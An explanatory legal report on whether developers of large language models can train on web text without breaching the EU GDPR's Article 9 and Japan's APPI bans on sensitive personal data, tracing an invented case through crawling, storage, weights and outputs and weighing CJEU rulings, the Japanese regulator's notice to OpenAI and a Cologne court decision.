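# Can language model developers comply with prohibitions on sensitive personal data?

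## What the rules forbid and how a language model comes into contact with them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Web pages contain many facts about people, and some of those facts, such as an illness, a faith or a prison sentence, can seriously harm them. The European Union and Japan forbid companies to handle such facts unless an exception applies.

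Lawyers, regulators and developers disagree about whether anyone can obey these bans and still train on web text. Some hold that the training itself breaks the law. Others think that reasonable precautions are enough to comply. Still others think that nobody can fully comply, so legislators have to make an exception for AI. The answer depends largely on the exact wording of the two laws and on which stages of building a model they cover.

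### The European ban

The European ban is Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, remind engineers that such information remains personal data after someone puts it online. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data, which for a language model is usually the developer. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU, such as a developer in California, when they process data about people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services, including free ones.

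Article 9(1) prohibits processing data that reveal someone's political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, or racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits processing health data, genetic data, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers biometric data, such as measurements of a face, when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. All of these are usually called special-category data, a term used here to include the Japanese equivalent when both are meant. The word "revealing" broadens the ban, since a page can reveal a person's religion without naming it, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to rule on how broad the categories are.

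Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. Several concern employers, hospitals, courts and membership bodies such as churches, and are of little use to a company that trains models on web text. Four look more promising:

- The person has given explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. A developer who relied on this would have to find and ask everyone whom the web pages mention.
- The person has manifestly made the data public. This depends on who published the fact, so it does not cover everything that happens to be online.
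- The processing is necessary for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest.
- The processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The research and public-interest exceptions both need a basis in EU or national law, and that law must provide safeguards for the people concerned. A company cannot create such a basis by calling its work research.

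For ordinary personal data, such as a job title, Article 6 lets a company rely on its own "legitimate interests" if the person's interests and rights do not override them. Article 9(2), which lists the exceptions for sensitive data, contains no such balancing test. A developer with a fair argument for training on the web in general may therefore have none for training on a diagnosis that appears on a page.

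Article 10, rather than Article 9, governs data about criminal convictions. A company may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards.

### The Japanese ban

Japan's counterpart is Article 20(2) of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), a business must not acquire "sensitive personal information" unless the person has consented in advance or an exception applies. This report uses another common translation, "special care-required personal information". Article 2(3) defines it as personal information about someone's medical history, criminal record, race, creed or social status, or about the harm that person has suffered from a crime. The government can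 add items by Cabinet Order if they need special care to prevent unjust discrimination, prejudice or other disadvantage. The APPI protects only living people. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) explains that the APPI, like the GDPR, binds foreign companies, to the extent that they handle information about people in Japan in connection with serving customers there.

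The two lists share some items but not all. The Japanese column below includes only the items in Article 2(3) and omits any that a Cabinet Order adds.

| Kind of fact | GDPR | APPI |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Article 9 | listed, as race |
| Religious or philosophical belief | Article 9 | listed, as creed |
| Political opinions | Article 9 | no separate entry |
| Health | Article 9 | listed, as medical history |
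| Trade-union membership | Article 9 | not listed |
| Sex life and sexual orientation | Article 9 | not listed |
| Genetic data, and biometric data for identification | Article 9 | not listed |
| Criminal record | Article 10 | listed |
| Harm suffered from a crime | not listed | listed |
| Social status | not listed | listed |

For web text, the most useful Japanese exception is the one for information that is already public, which is much wider than its European equivalent. Article 20(2) permits acquisition when the person concerned, a national or local government body or an academic research institution has made the information public. It also covers information made public by those listed in Article 57(1), namely broadcasters, newspapers and other news organisations, professional writers, religious organisations and political organisations. The regulator can add more publishers by order.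 The research exceptions are narrower for companies than for universities, because a company can use them only when it obtains the information from an academic institution with which it is doing joint research.

The two bans also cover different acts. The GDPR forbids *processing*, which Article 4(2) defines as any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, use, disclosure and even erasure. The ban therefore applies to every later step as well as to collection. Strictly speaking, a developer who collects a sensitive page and then deletes it has processed it twice. The APPI's Article 20(2) forbids *acquisition*, which happens when someone obtains the information. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the regulator that applies the APPI, counts gathering training data as acquisition. Its *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), which includes a notice to ChatGPT's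 developer OpenAI, applies Article 20(2) to information that the company collects for machine learning.

Once a Japanese business has the information, Article 18 of the APPI limits the business to using it for a stated purpose, and Article 27 generally requires consent before the business gives personal data to anyone else. But "personal data" has a narrower meaning in Japan than in Europe. It means information in a database organised so that a computer can search it for particular personal information. Raw web text may not meet that definition, and it is even less clear that a trained model does.

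Both laws are changing, but for now the two bans stand as described. Japan promulgated an amendment on 17 July 2026 adding an exception for making statistics and some AI models, though most of it takes effect on a date the government will set within two years of promulgation, according to the lawyer Watanabe (2026) in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*. EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a position for amending the GDPR, which they will now negotiate with the other EU institutions, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

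### How developers build a language model

Building a language model starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. Large developers run their own crawlers, and many developers also use collections that others have made. Nolte and colleagues name two of these collections, Common Crawl, which is an archive of web pages, and The Pile, which is a set of training text. The collected text can run to trillions of words, and nobody reads more than a tiny sample of it.

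Filtering software then removes menus, advertisements, duplicates, spam, and pages that score badly on some measure of quality. Developers can also set it to look for personal details, which is easy for an email address and much harder for a sentence about somebody's illness.

The remaining text goes through a tokeniser, a program that cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The dataset is now a long row of numbers. The developer can convert these back into words at any time, so tokenising does not make the data anonymous.

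The longest stage is pretraining. The model is a large calculation that takes in a row of tokens and gives, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers inside the calculation that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. The training program takes a passage from the dataset, has the model calculate its probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that in fact follows. It scores the error as

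$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding tokens}).$$

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one in a hundred, and about 0.7 if it gave one in two. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process on other text. After trillions of tokens, the model's predictions are good enough to produce fluent writing, and many of those predictions depend on facts. Nolte and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", and it continued with "Trump". They chose a famous person to avoid exposing anyone else, but the mechanism is the same for a private person.

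After pretraining, the developer could delete the dataset and the model would still run. The weights contain no separate entry for each document. Training on each passage changes many weights, all of which also change during training on many other passages.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen material, such as example answers to typical questions, or on ratings of the model's own answers. It makes helpful replies more likely and can make the model more likely to refuse requests for private details. Some developers also use conversations with users at this stage, which brings in personal data that never appeared on the web.

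A developer deploys a model either by running it on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights for others to download. To answer a question, the system calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Many products also search the web to give the model current pages to work from, and some check the answer with a filter before the user sees it.

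### One forum post at four points

The bans may apply at four points in this process: the crawl, the stored dataset, the weights and the outputs. They work differently at each, as an invented case shows. Hana Novak is a bookkeeper with no public role. A neighbour writes in a local internet forum that "Hana Novak at number 12 has HIV".

The sentence is health data under Article 9 if Novak lives in the EU, and part of her medical history under Article 2(3) if she lives in Japan. She has not consented to anything or published the fact herself. The Japanese exception lists the publishers it covers, and private neighbours are not among them. If a newspaper had printed the same sentence, a developer could have acquired it lawfully in Japan. The European exception for public data would still not have applied, because it covers only facts that Novak herself made public.

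During the crawl, the program saves the forum page along with millions of others. Saving the page counts as collection under the GDPR and, on the PPC's reading, as acquisition under the APPI. Nobody at the company wanted the sentence or knows it is there, but neither law has an exception for data obtained by accident.

The sentence stays in the stored dataset unless a filter removes it. Storage is processing, so the European ban applies for as long as the file exists. The Japanese ban covers acquisition, so it applies again only if the developer shares the dataset and the recipient acquires the sentence. The PPC's *個人情報保護法における規律について* (2025), a set of slides from its secretariat, describes the sharing of data this way. The dataset is also the only place where removal is simple, because a developer who knows what to look for can search for Novak's name and delete the line.

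Each time pretraining passes over the sentence, "HIV" becomes slightly more probable after Novak's name and address, and this happens more often if other sites have copied the post. The weights contain no separate line that the developer could delete. Later training may remove the effect, or the model may become able to reproduce the sentence, which researchers call memorisation. Nolte and colleagues argue that a model from which people can retrieve personal data is itself personal data, so storing, sharing or fine-tuning it counts as processing. Hamburg's data protection commissioner maintains that language models contain no personal data. This disagreement matters less for the developer under Article 20(2), because a developer that trains on text it already has acquires nothing new from outside.

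The outputs come last, when a user asks whether Hana Novak is ill. The model may repeat what the neighbour wrote, or it may decline to answer although its weights would allow it to. If the product searches the web, it may fetch the forum page, which counts as a new collection of the data and can happen even if a filter removed the post before training. Because the model produces probable text, it may also name an illness that no page has connected with her. The PPC's 2023 notice warns users that such text can contain false personal information. When an answer discloses Novak's diagnosis, the GDPR treats the disclosure as another act of processing. In Japan, a business that asked the question and kept the answer may itself have acquired her medical history without her consent.

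## The view that training on web text breaks the prohibition

On the strictest reading of the GDPR, a developer breaks the law the moment its crawler saves the neighbour's post about Hana Novak. A filter that deletes the post an hour later does not undo the breach. The fullest case for this reading comes from Korff (2024), in *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, a note by an emeritus professor of international law. It responds to draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions. With the court rulings that support it, the argument has five premises:

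1. Article 9 covers facts that a reader can deduce as well as facts that a text states, so web text is full of special-category data.
2. If a company collects data in bulk, one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the ban.
3. The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" requires a clear act by the person whom the data describe.
4. Nobody can collect explicit consent from everyone mentioned on the web.
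5. No other exception fits the pretraining of a commercial model.

Pretraining a commercial model on web text is therefore illegal in the EU. The argument does not apply in the same form to Japan, because Japan's exception for public information is wider.

The premises rest mostly on rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. None of the rulings below was about training an AI model, so each step requires an argument that the Court's reasoning extends to training.

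### Facts that a reader can deduce

The main authority for the first premise is the CJEU's 2022 judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, usually called OT. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission was to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Although a name is not sensitive in itself, a couple's names together often show whether they are of the same sex. The Court held that publishing data from which readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

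Article 9 could have been read more narrowly. It refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sex life, and the Court accepted that "concerning" seems to imply a more direct link. *What is in a name*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, sets out this narrower reading, under which names such as Max or Alex do not concern anybody's sexual orientation, even if they help a reader guess it. The Court rejected the distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would weaken the protection.

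Two years later the Court went further in Lindenapotheke, summarised in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines through Amazon, and customers entered their names, addresses and the medicines they wanted. The Court classed these orders as health data even where the medicine needed no prescription. Customers might have been buying for a relative, but the Court considered it sufficient that the medicine was, with a certain degree of probability, for the customer. It again relied on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection, an argument that the legal site datenrecht.ch calls the "all-purpose weapon" of data protection law.

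This reading has no obvious limit. Asking in a forum where to buy kosher food gives a clue about religion, and recommending a knee surgeon gives one about health. If every clue counts, the special categories cover a large part of what people write about themselves and each other. Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General (an official who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide), recognized this problem and suggested separating data that are sensitive by themselves from data that become revealing only when combined. According to Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023), the Court neither endorsed nor contradicted this suggestion.

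The strict view can still hold with a narrower first premise, though. The neighbour named Novak's illness outright, and Korff thinks it almost impossible for a crawl of the internet to avoid collecting statements this direct. The wide reading matters more for what a developer could do about the problem. A filter that removed every sentence linking a named person to a diagnosis would leave in a post saying that Novak visits the infectious-diseases clinic every month, and under OT and Lindenapotheke that post would probably still be health data.

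### One item in a bulk collection

The second premise comes from a dispute between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. Meta recorded its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their Facebook accounts. Some of the sites concerned matters covered by Article 9, but most did not. In a single paragraph of its 2023 judgment, the CJEU held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the set if it "contains at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies.

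Under the same judgment, the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. The ban therefore covers the neighbour's post even if Novak does not have HIV and the developer had no interest in her. The EDPB repeated these points in its draft guidelines, and Korff applies them to crawling. On this account, filtering comes too late because collection is already a form of processing.

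The rule on mixed data may not apply to a crawler. The Court stated it in its preliminary observations but not in its formal answers, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). Meta was also linking each item to a known user's account, whereas a crawler saves pages without trying to build a file on anyone. And the rule is worded for data that the company cannot separate "at the time of collection", but a developer could run a classifier on each page and store only what passes. On Korff's reasoning, this would still break the rule because the program has to fetch a page before checking it. However, the Court has not said that holding a page in memory for a few milliseconds counts as collecting it *en bloc* with all the others.

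These doubts affect how much of the dataset is unlawful more than whether the developer has broken the law. Article 9 sets no minimum quantity, so saving Novak's post without an exception is a breach even if the rest of the collection is unaffected. If the rule on mixed data applies, the breach extends to billions of harmless sentences stored in the same set, and the developer has to justify the entire dataset rather than delete one line.

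### The person's own clear act

The CJEU's judgment in the Meta case leaves developers little room to rely on the exception for public data, which would otherwise look like their best defence because much of the web is public. The Court reads Article 9(2) strictly because it makes exceptions to a prohibition. The person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public, and the exception covers only data that people publish about themselves. Visiting a website does not qualify. Typing something into a site or clicking a "Like" button qualifies only if the user knowingly chose to show it to an unlimited number of people, for example through the privacy settings.

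The exception also arose in a second case against Meta, involving the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems. According to Taylor Wessing's *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean*, he received adverts for products and events aimed at gay people, although he had posted nothing about his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. He had mentioned it at a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019, which was streamed and later appeared on YouTube. According to the passages that Korff quotes, the Court could not rule out that Schrems had manifestly made his orientation public at the panel, but it held that this would not entitle Meta to process *other* data about it.

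So if Novak gave a recorded talk about living with HIV, a developer might lawfully use the transcript, but it still could not lawfully use the neighbour's post.

Critics can fairly reply that many people publish sensitive facts about themselves. Politicians state their opinions and patients blog about their treatment, and the exception may well cover much of this material. But the controller has to show that its processing is lawful, as the Court repeated in the Meta case, and a crawler usually collects a page without information about who wrote each sentence or what settings they chose. If the rule on mixed data also applies, a single post by a neighbour revealing such facts about someone else would bring the whole dataset under the prohibition, however many voluntary blogs it also contained.

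A German court treated people in Novak's position differently. In 2025 the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reports that the court refused. It recognised that people who appear in other users' posts cannot make those posts private or object to the training. But Meta's interest prevailed because the court considered the intrusion slight, given Meta's precautions, and thought any specific disadvantage to these people unlikely, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

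Article 6 allows that kind of balancing for ordinary personal data. But the balancing does not show that Novak made her diagnosis public, and Article 9(2) has no exception for slight intrusions. The Cologne decision is better understood as a refusal to apply the ban in full than as a different reading of "manifestly made public".

### Consent and the remaining exceptions

Hardly anyone disputes the fourth premise. Tracing Novak and everyone else in the dataset to ask for their consent would mean gathering much more personal data. The Court also held in Schrems's case that a person who makes a fact public does not thereby consent to the processing of other data about it.

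An opt-out does not help either. Meta let its users object to AI training, although CR-online complains that the company hid the option deep in its apps' settings. Silence from someone who did not find the form is not explicit consent, and the form did not help people whom others had written about. A developer could avoid the problem by training only on text whose subjects had all agreed, but that would rule out training on the open web.

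The fifth premise is more contentious. Korff finds only three possible routes for commercial training on crawled data: consent, data that people have manifestly made public, and necessity for a contract. Article 9(2) contains no separate exception for contracts, but Korff treats signing a contract as a form of explicit consent. This route doesn't apply to Novak, who has no contract with the developer. A developer can also use the exceptions for research, statistics and substantial public interest, but only if it can point to a law that supports them.

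The EU's *AI Act* of 2024 does not seem to be that law, although the Cologne court gave it some weight. Freshfields (2025) explains that the court pointed to recital 105, which acknowledges that developers need large volumes of data to train generative models, and concluded that the legislature did not regard such training as fundamentally unlawful under the GDPR. A recital is part of a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but does not create an exception by itself. Recital 105 is also mainly about copyright and contains none of the safeguards for individuals that Article 9(2) requires.

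*The Digital Omnibus* (Michael, 2026) notes that Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows developers of high-risk AI systems to process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Legislators would have had less need for this exception if a general permission to train already existed. Michael, a lawyer who broadly welcomes the European Commission's proposal to add an exception for sensitive data left over in AI training sets, says that under the present rules even accidental processing is a violation if no exception applies. The fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

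### A marketplace's duty to look first

A further ruling in December 2025 supported the strict view. The case concerned Russmedia, which runs a Romanian website for classified adverts. An anonymous user posted an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

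In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU rejected Russmedia's defence, which was in effect that it had only hosted what somebody else wrote. An online marketplace must now identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advert if neither is true and no other exception applies. The Court also held that a false claim about someone's sex life is still sensitive data, and that the EU's rules protecting hosts from liability for their users' content do not override the GDPR.

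Parts of the Court's reasoning in Russmedia apply easily to a developer. Russmedia counted as a controller because it published adverts for its own commercial purposes and reserved broad rights to reuse them. A developer that chooses to crawl the web for its own product has a weaker claim than Russmedia to be a mere intermediary. Russmedia's ignorance of the particular advert did not excuse it either, because the Court applied the duty to operators who know, or ought to know, that users are generally liable to post sensitive data. Every developer of a large language model knows that people post such data on the web. The Court also wanted the checks in place from the design of the service onwards, which is hard to reconcile with crawling first and filtering afterwards.

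Other parts of the ruling apply less well to training. The Court was concerned with publication, which exposes a fact to any internet user and may make it impossible to erase. A crawler copies a post that is already online into a private dataset, and the model may never repeat it. A marketplace can also ask its advertisers who they are, which a developer crawling the web cannot do. That second difference does not obviously favour the developer. The Court required Russmedia to verify consent because publishing without it would be unlawful, and being unable to verify consent does not give a developer consent.

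Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, thinks that several of the facts the Court relied on, such as broad terms of use and anonymous posting, are common to other online services. But Woods also says that the judgment depends on its particular facts, and that it is unclear how many of them must be present. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment's value as a precedent.

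Mondaq's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* objects on practical grounds that the categories are so broad that sensitive data are hard to detect, and that large-scale filters will probably reject lawful adverts. This objection is stronger for a marketplace than for a developer, because wrongly rejecting an advert stops someone from publishing it, while wrongly leaving a page out of a training set loses the developer a little text.

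Russmedia also gives some support to the opposing view. The Court described the duties as requiring "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which depend on the risks and circumstances of the processing. Woods notes that the Court did not impose strict liability for the separate duty to stop other sites from copying adverts, so an operator whose adverts are copied anyway has not automatically broken the law. A developer with good filters could argue that it deserves the same treatment. The reply is that this leniency concerned what other people did with the data. The Court did not suggest that a marketplace could itself publish sensitive data without an exception if it had tried hard to avoid doing so.

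### A conclusion that covers every model

If all five premises hold, every general-purpose model trained on web text was made by breaching EU law, however careful its developer was. The breach occurs when the crawler collects the data, so it does not matter whether the finished weights contain personal data or whether a user ever extracts a diagnosis. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a related view of memorisation, in which the violation may arise during development and each later extraction may be further processing. The paper contrasts this with the view that memorised data nobody has extracted is like a record in a system nobody has broken into, where the risk is real but unrealised.

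Few opponents of AI training state the conclusion this broadly. Korff comes closest, though he hedges by writing that large-scale scraping should "(almost?) always" be assessed under Article 9. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU*, Schrems's campaign group noyb connected his case to the way Meta, X and OpenAI gather training data. The consumer organisations and a legal opinion by Simpliant (2025) criticised Meta's plan specifically. The opinion lists bans, deletion orders and fines among the possible consequences.

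Data protection authorities have been even more cautious. Hamburg's commissioner maintains that language models contain no personal data, but planned to bar Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing. Germany's federal commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the Cologne decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Neither commissioner found that all training on web text is illegal. The Belgian and French authorities have accepted that a company can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, a position Korff calls wrong.

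Those who accept the conclusion regard Article 9 as a protection of fundamental rights, which an industry cannot weaken by ignoring it on a large scale. The case law gives them some support. In the Meta judgment the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whatever the stated purpose of the processing, and in OT it refused to let a public authority justify an intrusion by its lack of staff. The Court also ruled as it did in Russmedia even though, as Woods points out, the ruling did not match existing industry practice. Korff expects the Schrems judgment to force large changes in how companies collect data in bulk for advertising, and sees no reason to treat AI training more leniently. On this view, legislators who want a different result can amend the law.

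Critics find the conclusion that training on web text breaks the prohibition so implausible that they think one of the premises must be wrong. The EU spent years writing rules for general-purpose models, and they argue that it would be strange to regulate in such detail a product that nobody could lawfully make. The Cologne court used recital 105 in roughly this way. The court also thought it practically impossible to anonymise all the data that training requires, according to Mondaq's *AI vs Privacy*, and found that the possible presence of sensitive data did not outweigh Meta's precautions.

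This reasoning is weaker than it looks. The AI Act expressly operates alongside the GDPR, so regulating a product under one law does not make it lawful under the other. The Cologne ruling came from a single national court in urgent proceedings, and CR-online reports that a similar application in Schleswig-Holstein failed in August 2025 for lack of urgency. Critics also have to say which premise is wrong. The third and fourth are very hard to attack, and dropping the second still leaves Novak's post in the dataset without an exception. Their best target is the assumption behind all five premises that a company's knowledge and intentions never matter under Article 9. The Court adopted that position in a case about a business that tracked identified users. It had already adapted the ban to what an operator can realistically do in GC and Others v CNIL, a 2019 ruling on search engines.

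## The view that reasonable precautions amount to compliance

On a more forgiving reading, both bans require a developer only to do what it reasonably can to keep sensitive facts out of its training data. Under this reading, the developer has not broken the law if the neighbour's post about Hana Novak gets past a good filter. This view has some official support, most of all in Japan.

### The PPC's instructions to OpenAI

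On 1 June 2023 the PPC, known in Japanese as 個人情報保護委員会, sent a notice to the two American companies that develop and provide ChatGPT. It told them not to acquire special care-required personal information about users or anyone else without prior consent, unless an exception in Article 20(2) applied. In particular, they were to do four things when collecting information for machine learning:

1. Make the efforts necessary to keep special care-required personal information out of what they collect.
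2. As soon as possible after collection, take measures to reduce as far as possible any such information that the material may contain.
3. If they still discover such information, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. If the person concerned, the PPC or a similar body asks or instructs them not to collect such information from a particular site or third party, comply unless they have a legitimate reason to refuse.

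Much of this wording is about effort. The Japanese phrase *dekiru kagiri*, "as far as possible", applies to both how quickly and how thoroughly OpenAI must clean the material after collecting it. The PPC didn't set a percentage of sensitive data that a filter must catch. For the collection itself, it asked for "necessary" efforts, and a company could make those efforts and still collect Novak's post.

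The rule on discovered information is stricter, because it requires a result by a deadline. Once OpenAI knows about the post, it must remove the post or make Novak unidentifiable before the material becomes a training dataset. But if no program or employee notices the post, OpenAI can train on it without breaching this rule. The duty to obey requests also requires a result, although the phrase "legitimate reason" leaves the company some room to refuse.

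The general instruction not to acquire sensitive information is not softened in this way, and it is not obvious how it fits with the rest. Yoichiro Itakura, a privacy lawyer, thought the PPC had allowed OpenAI to collect such data but not to acquire them. Sakamaki (2023), in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, reports that Itakura found this lenient compared with the PPC's existing rules. On Itakura's reading, a developer has a short time to clean up crawled data before the law treats the developer as having acquired anything.

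The PPC did not explain any such distinction, though, and it placed its instructions on collection under the heading of acquisition. It may have thought that some unlawful acquisition was unavoidable and only wanted OpenAI to keep it small. The practical result for a developer is much the same, since a company that followed all four instructions would have done what the regulator asked on this point.

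The PPC's advice to the public, published the next day, also supports the lenient reading. In it, the PPC wrote that it had kept in mind the balance between protecting individuals and the public benefits of new technology, such as higher productivity and better education. It would have had little to balance if it believed that every crawl of the web was illegal.

The notice has limited legal force. The PPC issued it under Article 147 of the APPI, and *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023), by the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, classes it as administrative guidance. Such guidance is a request for cooperation, and ignoring it is not an offence in itself. To compel a company, the PPC has to use Article 148, which provides for formal recommendations and then orders. Sakamaki calls the notice "only a slap on the hand" and says the PPC did not find that OpenAI had violated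 the law. The PPC reserved the right to do more if new concerns arose, but it does not appear to have announced any further action against OpenAI.

In its notice, the PPC told OpenAI not to handle sensitive information that users had typed in after opting out of training, and to publish its purposes in Japanese. But it gave no instruction about sensitive facts in a trained model's answers, or those the company discovers only after training. Privacy experts whom Sakamaki interviewed doubted that OpenAI could identify and delete one person's information after training.

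Itakura complained more broadly that the PPC had never settled when someone may search Google for a politician's illness without the politician's consent, so the problem was older than ChatGPT. Hiroshi Miyashita, a law professor at Chuo University, warned that strict enforcement against AI training could over-regulate search engines and sites that aggregate social media posts. This is one of the better arguments for the lenient reading, because if collecting sensitive facts from the web is always unlawful without consent or another exception, ordinary web search may be unlawful too.

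### How the EU's top court treated search engines

The CJEU had faced the same problem in 2019, in *GC and Others v CNIL*. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names. The links led to a satirical photomontage of a politician and to articles about a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, a criminal investigation of another politician, and a sentence for sexual assaults on minors. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, refused to take the matter up with Google, and the four went to court. The French judges asked the CJEU whether the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine.

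The ban on processing sensitive personal data applies to search engines because it covers every controller, as the Court explained in a press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019). But a search engine has to comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google did not publish the pages, but it is responsible for listing them and showing the links to people who search for a name. The operator therefore applies the ban by making a check when the person concerned asks for one, under the supervision of the national authorities. The barristers at 5RB write in *(1) GC (2) AF (3) BH (4) ED v CNIL* that a controller's full obligations "only bite" once someone requests delisting.

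A search engine operator may refuse a request to remove a link to sensitive data if the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. *GC v Google* (2019) ties this test to the exception for substantial public interest, so the operator still needs an exception once somebody has complained. If the operator is entitled to keep a link to an outdated report of criminal proceedings, it must at least rearrange the results so that the current legal position comes first.

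This view appeals to AI developers because they, like search engines, copy billions of pages that other people wrote without knowing what most of them contain. The Court could have concluded that search engines were illegal, but it adapted the ban to what an operator is able to do. The ruling leaves a gap, however, because nobody has ever established which exception Google relies on, as European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out. Before a request arrives, Google seems to process sensitive data under no named exception, and the Court allowed this to continue.

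European regulators have also asked ChatGPT's developer for precautions. In May 2024 the EDPB published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, a group of national authorities that were each investigating the chatbot. OpenAI had told them that it relied on legitimate interests to collect web text. The taskforce replied that adequate safeguards could help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interests. Its examples, quoted in 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, included precise collection criteria and the exclusion of certain kinds of data or of sources such as public social media profiles. It also said companies should delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training, which according to the law firm William Fry included special-category data.

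These safeguards closely resemble the PPC's instructions, but they are weaker evidence of compliance than they seem. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) notes that the taskforce's views are preliminary and do not bind the national investigations. The balancing test that safeguards can influence is also part of Article 6, which is separate from the prohibition on sensitive data. A regulator's recommendation to filter out diagnoses does not mean that the company may keep those the filter misses.

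### A German court applies the search-engine rule to training

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne came close to this view in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which lost the case, has put the written judgment online. In it, the judges accepted most of the strict argument, though the headlines did not suggest this.

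They were certain that Meta's dataset would contain special-category data. They applied the CJEU's wide reading of the categories and its rule on mixed datasets. They also agreed that the exception for data "manifestly made public" covers only what users post about themselves, reasoning that the exception amounts to a waiver of protection and that people can waive only their own protection.

Some German commentators want Article 9 to apply only to companies that look for sensitive information. The judges rejected this as well, because the CJEU had ruled it out. By this point, using the posts about third parties seemed plainly unlawful.

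The judges inferred from *GC v CNIL* that the nature of a company's activity can limit what the ban requires of the company but cannot exempt it altogether. They held that when a developer does not target sensitive data, the ban needs "activation" (*Aktivierung*) by a request from the third party to remove the data from the post or the training dataset. Nobody had shown them such a request, so they concluded that Article 9 did not forbid the training.

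The judges gave several reasons for extending the rule from search to AI. The CJEU's stricter judgments had concerned personalised advertising and orders for medicines, which they thought too different from training. The GDPR is meant to protect the free movement of data as well as the people the data describe. A literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, although the AI Act's preamble says the EU should take a leading role in trustworthy AI. The judges also inferred that the legislature did not consider scraping generally illegal, because it knew about the practice but wrote no rule to permit it.

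That inference is the weakest part of the judgment, because a legislature that says nothing about a prohibition normally leaves it in place. The appeal to *GC v CNIL* is better, because it rests on something the CJEU decided.

Under this ruling, if Novak's neighbour had written the post on Facebook, Meta could have trained on it until she asked for its removal. Meta had also taken precautions, which the judges weighed under Article 6. According to heise online, Meta said it would de-identify details including full names, telephone numbers and postal addresses. They would enter the dataset only in unstructured, tokenised form. These measures do not make people anonymous, and Meta left faces in photographs uncovered, but the judges had no doubt that they lowered the overall risk.

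A developer that crawls the open web can rely on only part of this reasoning. When the judges considered whether Meta had a less intrusive alternative, they described web scraping as a considerably more serious intrusion, because Meta's precautions would not work there. They also refused to base people's reasonable expectations on the industry's scraping practices. But their argument about the AI Act relied on scraping being common and known to legislators, and would apply equally to a web crawl.

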